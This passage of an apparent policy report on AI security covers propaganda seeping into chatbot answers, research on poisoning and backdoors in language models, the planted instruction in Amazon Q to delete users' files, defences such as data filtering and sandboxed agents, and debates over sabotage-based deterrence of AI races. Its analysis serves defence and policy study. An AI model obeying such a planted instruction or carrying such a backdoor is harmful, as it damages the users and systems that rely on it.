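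For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. They found citations to sources owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids don't fully explain them. Only 1% led to the Pravda network, while most led to openly Russian state media and institutions. Because the rate didn't rise before the vote, the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but seldom told readers when a source belonged to a state.

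Dougan's promise to change worldwide AI therefore looks like a boast. The network is still running, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes it relaying sanctioned Russian media inside the European Union. Its largest success may be its reputation. The data-voids study warns that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, and that panic about disinformation can make people distrust reliable news as well. If Russia's aim is to make people doubt what chatbots tell them, headlines about infected AI help even when the network has only a small effect on chatbots' answers.

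### Shared software and chips

An attacker can also tamper with the software around a model instead of the training data. Developers build their products from many of the same components, so one compromised component can reach thousands of companies.

In July 2025 a hacker slipped an instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to the public before noticing the change. The company said that an error in the hacker's code stopped the instruction from running and that no customer lost anything. A more careful attacker might have succeeded in deleting users' files. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security. Amazon fixed the problem by issuing a new version, which is much easier than retraining a model.

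Chips raise a similar fear, because few countries can make advanced ones and buyers can't easily inspect them. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to a proposal in the US Congress to make exported AI chips report their location, and claimed that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would help hackers. Supporters of the US proposal wanted to catch smugglers, and a chip can report its location without having a kill switch, but Chinese buyers may still be worried.

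The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but within weeks Chinese authorities were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20. Suspicion was probably not their only motive, since they also wanted to promote Chinese chips. Like the owner of a supposedly tampered model, Nvidia could not prove the absence of tampering to a customer with reasons to doubt it. A kill switch would also be dangerous for its owner, because anyone who stole the means to use it could disable a whole country's chips at once. Washington also has other ways to cut off foreign users. In June 2026 it got two models withdrawn just by sending Anthropic a letter.

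### What no one has shown against a leading model

Researchers have planted lasting, harmful backdoors in small models they trained themselves. Propagandists have got their pages into chatbots' search results, and a hacker has altered the software around a commercial assistant. No one has publicly shown that an outsider can plant a working backdoor in a leading model by putting text on the web.

Souly's fine-tuning test may be the closest anyone has come. It included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, but the researchers supplied the examples for their own customised copy, and other customers' models were unaffected.

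The results at larger scale are hard to predict. Hu's team expects leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones it tested, because success rose with every increase in size. But it tested only three sizes, the largest a small fraction of the size of a leading model, and it notes that developers now often add a stage of training on high-quality data, with unknown effects on the poison. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. An attacker would also have to publish its text long before the model appears, without knowing how the developer will filter or train on it, so it could hardly count on the backdoor in a war plan.

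### Defences

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. But the developer doesn't know what to look for. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

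Filtering the data is the obvious first defence. Existing filters already remove most planted text, but only by accident, because they discard most ordinary comments too. Graf's team suggests treating visitors' comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and checking what has changed on a page since it was last collected. Site owners could also require people to log in. These measures would make an attack harder, but a filter has to be nearly perfect if a few hundred documents are enough. Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 97%. The 300 that get through are still more than the 250 in Souly's experiment. Some developers also use software to rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, this removed the gibberish type of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

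Defences during and after training are less certain. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that reduce the influence of suspicious examples, detect a poisoned model or retrain it to correct its behaviour. Many require access to the model's weights, which a hospital renting a chatbot doesn't have. Souly's team found that further clean training slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, but they couldn't predict by how much. They also say detection needs more research.

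For agents, Hu's team thinks it is more practical to check each action before it happens. An operator can run the agent in a sealed-off part of the computer, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve anything risky. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, because the agent has to attempt the harmful command whatever set it off. The team recommends this approach but gives no figure for how many attacks it would stop.

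Propaganda in search results is easier to reduce. Greene and Shapiro found that Google's Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. So each company has solved a part of the problem that some of its rivals haven't. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude, which would help with known networks but not with sites too new to be on it.

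Wrong answers in plain text are still the hardest to guard against, because there is no dangerous command to block. A civil defence agency that translates flood warnings with AI could have a person, or another company's model, check a sample of them. The second model is a limited safeguard, because developers collect much of the same public web and one set of planted documents could reach both models.

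## The proposal to deter AI races by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could help keep the peace by threatening to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that seeks AI dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

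The proposal came out in March 2025, a year before drones hit Amazon's data centres, and critics have discussed it mainly in terms of the United States and China. The attacker in the proposal wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence, not to hurt people who rely on AI today. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The argument

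A state that alone controlled superintelligence could use huge numbers of AIs as scientists to develop new weapons, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals could die along with everyone else. The rivals' survival is at risk in both cases, and promises wouldn't reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an assurance by the United States that its superintelligence was peaceful.

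Rivals can also act on their fear. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings that are too large and too hot to hide easily, and security at most AI companies is poor. A frightened state that can stop a project will therefore threaten to sabotage it rather than wait. Every state can foresee this, so none makes an unchecked bid for superintelligence that it expects to lose before finishing.

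Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter attempts at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next AI systems. They distinguish this from AI that only helps human researchers.

The argument works only if a state notices a rival's bid, recognises it as one, is able to stop it and is willing to risk trying. Critics have disputed all four conditions.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

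MAIM's name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but MAIM works differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
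| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| What has to stay protected | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, in which the rival is supposed to give up because it expects its AI project to fail.

This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One missing feature is that the victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of losing a project can discourage a state no matter who the saboteur is. That is true, though a victim that can't identify the saboteur might retaliate against the wrong country.

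Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, as enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. MAIM instead depends on a first strike being effective.

### Measures to keep it stable

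Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states ready to sabotage each other could start a war by accident, so they propose several safeguards. One is a clear escalation ladder, running from covert interference to open attacks and wider hostilities. Suppose China learned that an American company was about to hand all its research over to AI. China might protest first, then covertly slow the work, and threaten an open attack only if Washington ignored both. At each stage the United States could recognise the warning and back down.

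They would also build the largest AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They want rivals to be able to observe each other, as Russia and Western countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose checks on where chips are and inspections that use AI. With better information, states could avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services.

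A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can spy on and sabotage each other without one, but the more stable versions need verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can replace it with something more reliable.

### Noticing a bid

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can see enough of each other's AI work for deterrence to succeed. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which satellite images don't show. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which it had built for far less money than comparable American models. Progress could also come in bursts, at a dozen or more companies at once, and each government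 would have reasons to hide it.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for AI dominance, and attack. Arnold also worries that the United States might miss a new type of model until China had already won the race.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how common the mistaken attacks could be. Suppose an intelligence service detects 90% of real bids and has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. If the chance of a real bid is 1% a year, only about 15% of its alarms are genuine. If the chance is 20% a year, about 82% are. In general, the less likely a bid is, the more likely an alarm is to be false. Two officials who start with different estimates of that likelihood could therefore look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether to attack.

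Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They note, correctly, that governments already spy on each other's AI projects, and they argue that more transparency would reduce mistakes. But a government with a policy of sabotaging suspected bids for superintelligence is more likely to attack over a false alarm, so MAIM makes each mistake more dangerous even if it makes mistakes rarer.

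Arnold also points out that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal it. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts this and says stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

### Drawing the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three are about the red line: a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is.

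Fully automated AI research is a poor red line by these standards, because AI takes over research gradually. If AI does 60% of a company's research one year, then 75%, 88% and 95%, a rival that did nothing at 88% would struggle to justify a war at 95%. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Abecassis adds that a model built for ordinary programming will usually also be better at AI research, so a company could approach the line while working on a commercial product.

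The line may also come too late. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be enough time to respond. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws also often contain vague words such as "reasonable".

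Neither example is very convincing. Nobody has switched off the American grid, but Volt Typhoon spent years getting into American utilities, which suggests that a vague threat can deter the worst attack but not the preparations for it. And "reasonable" works in law because judges settle arguments about what it means, while the United States and China have no judge to settle theirs.

Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can only see through inspections. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But this would hold back advanced AI in general, including its benefits, not just the most dangerous way of developing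 it. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once better monitoring exists. They don't explain how the first inspectors would get in, although satellite images of large building projects might be enough to start negotiations.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy and rebuild a damaged data centre. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the program that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the AI tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both teams, but he had yet to see it stop either one. He admits the sample is small.

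Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Stopping a single project would take fewer strikes, but its owner could then move the work to other data centres.

How much a country gains by delaying a rival depends on how close the race is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A nine-month setback for American developers would have given China a three-month lead, while a country five years behind would have gained little. But once China was ahead, the United States would have had the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects.

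Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a credible threat would deter a state. The state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or carried on and was attacked, so it might as well carry on.

This overstates the problem, because a state that gives up only the recursion can keep the rest of its AI. Suppose ordinary AI is worth 10 to a government, dominance is worth 100, and a successfully sabotaged programme is worth nothing. If p is the probability that sabotage succeeds, a bid for dominance is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 10 only if p is above 90%. If dominance is worth 1,000, p has to be above 99%.

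The saboteur could instead threaten further damage. If a failed bid also lost the government 50, the bid would be worth 100 × (1 − p) − 50p, and p would only have to exceed 60%. MIRI similarly concludes that because sabotage alone is unlikely to be reliable enough, MAIM would drift towards deterrence by punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Deterrence by punishment would be much more dangerous. Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious government might hold back at a lower risk of failure than its expected gains would imply.

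Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals threatened sabotage mainly over recursion, it might choose a less risky way to develop AI. And if it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions. They still believe that a state under these pressures would hold back in practice, but most of their reply supports a weaker claim, that MAIM would make a race slower and easier for other states to understand.

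### Whether anyone would dare

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat of sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat to show that vague red lines can work, but if that threat does deter attacks, it is also a reason to doubt that China would sabotage an American project.

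Most people also consider training a model legitimate and bombing a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments realise how dangerous superintelligence could be. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotage is self-defence.

The RAND researchers are most concerned about misunderstandings. They expect each side to watch the other's AI with near paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could end in war, because a state that expects an attack on its own project has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such pressures come from the race itself and that an escalation ladder gives governments a chance to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that both racing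 and deterrence make nuclear escalation more likely, but says it is unclear which is worse.

That paper also argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. Some evidence that beliefs matter comes from RAND exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Participants who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

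Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, saw little sign that either government thought this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a burst of automated research that could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is therefore about how fast AI will improve, a question that studying the Cold War can't settle.

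### Research and public services in the same building

Even a careful saboteur may be unable to stop a research project without harming the public. When Ukrainian drones set fire to the Yandex data centre in Sasovo, which housed two AI supercomputers, the company warned that some of its services might be unavailable, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Building data centres in remote places puts fewer people near an attack, but it doesn't protect a distant hospital whose software runs there.

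Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. Arnold doubts that either the United States or China would do this accurately and in time. The recursion that MAIM is meant to deter, in which AI systems do AI research, is especially hard to distinguish from acceptable work. These systems would spend much of their time reading, writing code and planning experiments, all of which is inference, the same kind of computing used to answer customers' questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats telling AI workloads apart as an unsolved problem and includes the question of whether chips designed for inference could be used to train models.

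States could agree to keep research and public services in separate buildings. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised infrastructure as one possible part of a deal. Separation would protect the public from an attack on a research project, but could leave it worse off if an attack hit the data centres that serve it. At present, a developer that loses those data centres can probably move its customers onto its research chips. A strict agreement would forbid that, or at least require the developer to explain to a suspicious rival why a research site had suddenly started serving customers.

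### Staying vulnerable on purpose

MAIM also conflicts with a government's ordinary duty to protect its infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles so that both stayed exposed to retaliation. By the same reasoning, a country that makes its AI projects impossible to sabotage removes the threat meant to restrain it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI development in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further and suggests a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

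After the strikes of 2026, the United Arab Emirates considered putting data centres underground, and Russia's digital ministry recommended bunkers for strategic ones, both in response to drones. But a rival that followed MAIM strictly would have to ask whether the bunkers were also meant to protect a bid for superintelligence, which would be harder to check once the computers were underground.

Some protection is compatible with MAIM. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't ban defences against bombers, and states could similarly allow nets and guns that stop cheap drones but not a superpower's missiles. Backups for public services are mostly compatible with it too, since a second copy of a bank's records doesn't protect a research project.

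Computer security is harder to divide in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Companies would therefore need security good enough to stop thieves from copying their models. A company might keep criminals out while remaining vulnerable to China's best hackers, but those hackers could then steal the model as well as disrupt it, and a stolen model can spread further. The MIRI agenda has the same difficulty. It calls for strong security against theft but also raises the question of whether security could be harmful because it stops other countries from seeing what a project is doing.

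RAND researchers have proposed the opposite of MAIM. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and each would disperse, harden and duplicate its infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

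These plans give a government much better protection against an attacker like Iran, which isn't trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. But preparing for an attack can look like preparing to race. Mazarr's protective steps include concealing parts of the AI industry, yet his strategy also relies on transparency to reassure China. Chinese officials who noticed the concealment might not believe the reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would cause panic.

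### What the 2026 strikes do and don't test

Neither set of strikes was meant to stop a bid for AI dominance. Iran hit Amazon data centres that mainly served ordinary businesses. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, as Connor Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia had never rivalled the United States or China in AI, according to the article that Meduza republished. The strikes therefore don't show whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state from making such a bid.

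The drone attacks are better evidence about whether sabotage is practical. Drones much cheaper than their targets put large data centres out of action, which supports the claim that AI projects are vulnerable. But by Yandex's account, all three of its supercomputers survived and the company moved them elsewhere, so the attacks seem to have delayed its research rather than stopped it. They also disrupted taxis, email and payments for people who had nothing to do with that research.

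The Yandex strikes also showed that an attacker may not know what it has destroyed, a problem that the debate over MAIM has mostly neglected. For more than two weeks after the first strike, outsiders could only guess whether the supercomputers had survived, and after that the only information came from Yandex. A state climbing an escalation ladder needs to know whether its last attack worked before it decides on the next. It can't rely on the victim to tell it, because the victim might exaggerate the damage to avoid another attack or play it down to reassure customers.

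Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres are weak evidence about whether attacks under MAIM would escalate. Russia, a nuclear-armed country, didn't respond with nuclear weapons, but the two had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years. Under MAIM, a state might have to attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime over an AI system the rival was still building.

In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls if states have such strong reasons to stop each other's AI projects. Governments may not have feared a bid for superintelligence enough to act, or may have doubted that sabotage would work. Some covert sabotage may also have happened already, with the victims mistaking it for ordinary faults.

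## What governments threaten in return for an attack

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded. Governments have far more experience threatening to retaliate after an attack, and several renewed such threats in 2026. In these statements, they rarely mention AI services and never specify how severe an attack on one would have to be to prompt retaliation.

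### What a threat needs

Suppose a government would gain 10, in arbitrary units, from disabling a rival's main AI service for a week. It expects a 60% chance that the rival will identify it as the attacker, a 50% chance that the rival will then respond, and a loss of 30 from any response. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30, or 9, so the attack looks worthwhile. If the rival convinces the government that it is 80% likely to respond once it identifies the attacker, the expected loss rises to 14.4, which exceeds the gain. But if the government expects to suffer half of that loss through sanctions or bombing even if it doesn't attack, attacking adds only 7.2 and looks worthwhile again.

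To deter an attack, a government must be able to identify the attacker, set a clear threshold for responding, threaten a response the attacker believes it will carry out, and assure other states that they will be left alone if they hold back. Private ownership of AI services makes all of this harder.

The Department of Defense wrote in its 2018 nuclear review that rivals must recognise that the United States can identify attackers and hold them accountable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, says the United States usually can do so for major cyber operations. Publishing proof that convinces other countries is harder. Much of the evidence about an attack on an AI service sits on a company's own computers, and these services fail so often that investigators first have to establish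 whether there was an attack.

Thresholds for retaliation are just as hard to set, because an attack on AI can be hard to recognize. An army crossing a border is obvious, but a chatbot that loses a third of its requests for a day might be under attack or might have a bad update, and a tampered model gives no visible sign.

An attacker may also doubt that a president would risk a war over a company's servers, or be unsure which country would have to respond. Amazon is an American company, its damaged buildings were in Bahrain and the UAE, and some customers who lost service were in neither country. Gekker and colleagues point out that the United States has made no clear commitment about attacks on privately owned AI systems, so a rival could reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable.

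Assurance, the promise to withhold punishment if no attack occurs, gets the least attention. For example, China already faces American limits on advanced chips, and a threat to tighten them has less force if Chinese officials expect tighter limits anyway.

### The American cyber strategy

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, promises to "impose consequences on those who do act against us". Its statement that "We will not confine our responses to the “cyber” realm" leaves room for sanctions, arrests or military force after a computer attack. As examples of what American cyber operators can do, the strategy cites their part in the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

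The document mentions data centres twice. One passage lists them with the power grid, banks, water utilities and hospitals as critical infrastructure to harden and recover quickly. Another promises to secure "the AI technology stack", including data centres and models. The threat to punish attackers is in a different part of the document, which doesn't mention data centres or AI services. A foreign official could read these parts together as a warning not to attack American data centres, but the document doesn't state that warning explicitly.

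The strategy scorns the "ambiguous strategies" of earlier administrations, but it sets no threshold for responding and lists no responses. It is seven pages long, while its two predecessors were about 40 pages each, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it lacked "even the most basic blueprint". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) reports that the national cyber director had promised an accompanying action plan, but that none seems to have been published at the time.

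According to the same analysis, the past four administrations answered cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments. Foreign governments will probably give that record more weight than the promises in a seven-page document until the US government responds differently.

A new element of the US strategy could make American threats harder to interpret. The strategy offers companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", and the Congressional Research Service asks who would vet the companies, approve their targets and bear the liability. Suppose an AI provider traces a flood of traffic to computers in Vietnam and disables them, but the computers belong to a hospital and had been hijacked. Vietnam would have a complaint against the United States, and the real attacker would have learned nothing about what the US government itself was prepared to do.

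### NATO's undefined threshold

NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause. Jamie Shea, who ran NATO's division for emerging threats, said the alliance does not specify how bad an attack must be or what the response would be (ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list*). The vagueness is deliberate. Another senior official, David van Weel, later said "There is no set bar" and argued that this would itself deter attackers (The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*).

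NATO kept to that position in its July 2026 statements. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) reaffirms Article 5 and mentions hybrid threats, but sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The same month, the allies condemned Russian hacking of critical infrastructure and said they were ready to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", according to the text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*.

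Article 5 also commits allies to less than many people assume. Each ally decides what action is necessary, and that action need not be military. The treaty covers members' territory in Europe and North America, so it does not cover an American company's buildings in the Gulf.

The European Union imposed the penalties Russia received that month, sanctioning nine people and four organisations, including officers of Russian military intelligence. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls this the Union's largest package of cyber sanctions so far.

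### Nuclear threats

Since 2018, American policy has allowed the use of nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The examples, as NTI quotes them, begin with attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners. The policy is still in force. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 wording was "very good" and that no formal new review was planned (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August, Colby and the commander of America's nuclear forces confirmed that declared policy would stay the same (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026).

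A power grid is civilian infrastructure, and a large AI data centre probably is too. But the phrase "could include" is not a commitment, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear strike in response to the loss of AI services. A president might also refuse to use the country's largest nuclear options, which Colby said in August might cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about".

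Russia's doctrine, revised in late 2024, is more specific. As given in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), it allows nuclear use if an enemy disables critical state or military infrastructure and this would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. It also allows nuclear use after a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory. An attack on Yandex's taxi app would meet neither condition, but an attack on a data centre that carried military warnings might, and the attacker might not know that it carried them.

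In November 2025 China renewed its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which formally rules out a nuclear response to any attack on its AI services. It is unclear what China would do instead. In October 2025 it accused the American National Security Agency of hacking its national time centre, where damage could have disrupted communications, finance and power, Fortune (2025) reported. The response China Daily described was better protection for the centre. Chinese officials had promised "necessary measures" that January, but in response to American sanctions on a Beijing company, according to ABC News' *Beijing-based cyber group protests US sanctions for its alleged role in hacks*.

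### The proposed AI deterrence strategy

For their agenda, Gekker and colleagues asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate possible improvements to AI security. The group rated a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI most important, but it wasn't among the ten most cost-effective ideas, probably because many agencies would have to agree on it and no office is currently responsible for it.

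The strategy would consist of two documents. A detailed and largely classified one would set out how American officials should respond to different acts, such as stealing a model's weights, sabotaging a data centre or coercing a company's staff. A short public statement would warn other countries in deliberately vaguer terms. Gekker and colleagues suggest responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, and want the government to agree with companies beforehand on what each owes the other in a crisis.

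A secret plan saves time. Officials who have already agreed on a range of responses can act in days, whereas the British and American governments took almost eight months just to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. But a secret plan can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Only the public statement can do that, which again raises the question of how clear it should be.

The case for explicit red lines is that an attacker who doesn't know where the line is may cross it by mistake, and that a government that has publicly drawn one would be embarrassed to do nothing if it were crossed. Setting red lines would also require allies to settle their disagreements about what counts as an armed attack before a crisis.

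The argument against drawing a clear line is that it shows attackers how much they can get away with. It can also commit a government to a response it later doesn't want to carry out. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, but he didn't strike after a sarin attack near Damascus a year later. Gekker and colleagues add that declaring certain data centres vital shows enemies which ones are worth attacking, a problem that is more serious for AI than for most targets. Nuclear powers generally prefer some vagueness. In March 2026 President Macron said of France's nuclear deterrent, "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be." Britain is also "deliberately ambiguous" about its own.

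Vague threats work better when the possible response is nuclear than when it is a milder punishment for attacking AI services, such as sanctions. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, so even a slight chance of a nuclear response can stop an attack. A 1% chance of losing 30 to sanctions is an expected loss of 0.3, which is too small to deter an attack, so a mild punishment has to be close to certain.

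A government could announce that it will respond to any attack that kills people or stops emergency services, whatever equipment the attacker hits, without specifying the response. Basing the threat on harm would let the government avoid publishing a list of important buildings. However, the threat wouldn't cover purely commercial outages, and some attackers would take that as permission to cause them.

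### A week without a major AI provider

Suppose hackers take a large American AI provider offline and obstruct repairs for a week. Nobody is known to have died. Three weeks later, American intelligence agencies conclude with moderate confidence that the hackers worked for a foreign state, which denies it. Moderate confidence means the evidence is credible and plausible but isn't corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

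| Declared policy | What it commits a government to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber strategy | Unspecified consequences for the attacker | Whether this outage is serious enough, and which consequences |
| NATO's Article 5 | Nothing, unless the allies agree that it was an armed attack | The threshold, and what each ally would then do |
| US nuclear policy | Nothing | Whether the attack was "significant" and "strategic" |
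| Russian doctrine, if the provider were Russian | Nothing | Nuclear use, if the outage hampered Russia's nuclear forces |
| Chinese policy, if the provider were Chinese | No first use of nuclear weapons | Every other response |
| Proposed AI deterrence strategy | Whatever the classified document says | To outsiders, almost everything |

China's is the only firm commitment in the table, and it is a promise not to do something.

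Going by past practice, the United States would impose sanctions, charge some named hackers and persuade allies to join a statement. If it is only moderately confident about who attacked, it has good reason to stop there. If such judgements were right 70% of the time, a government that bombed on the strength of them would hit the wrong country three times in ten, whereas it could lift mistaken sanctions. But if a government waits a year for better evidence, its punishment will do little to discourage the next attacker.

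The answer depends more on the facts of the attack than on policy. If an ambulance service had relied on the provider and patients had died, pressure for a military response would be much stronger. If the outage had come hours before an invasion of an ally, the argument over Article 5 would hardly matter, because the invasion would trigger the article anyway.

### Did American power protect the Gulf's data centres?

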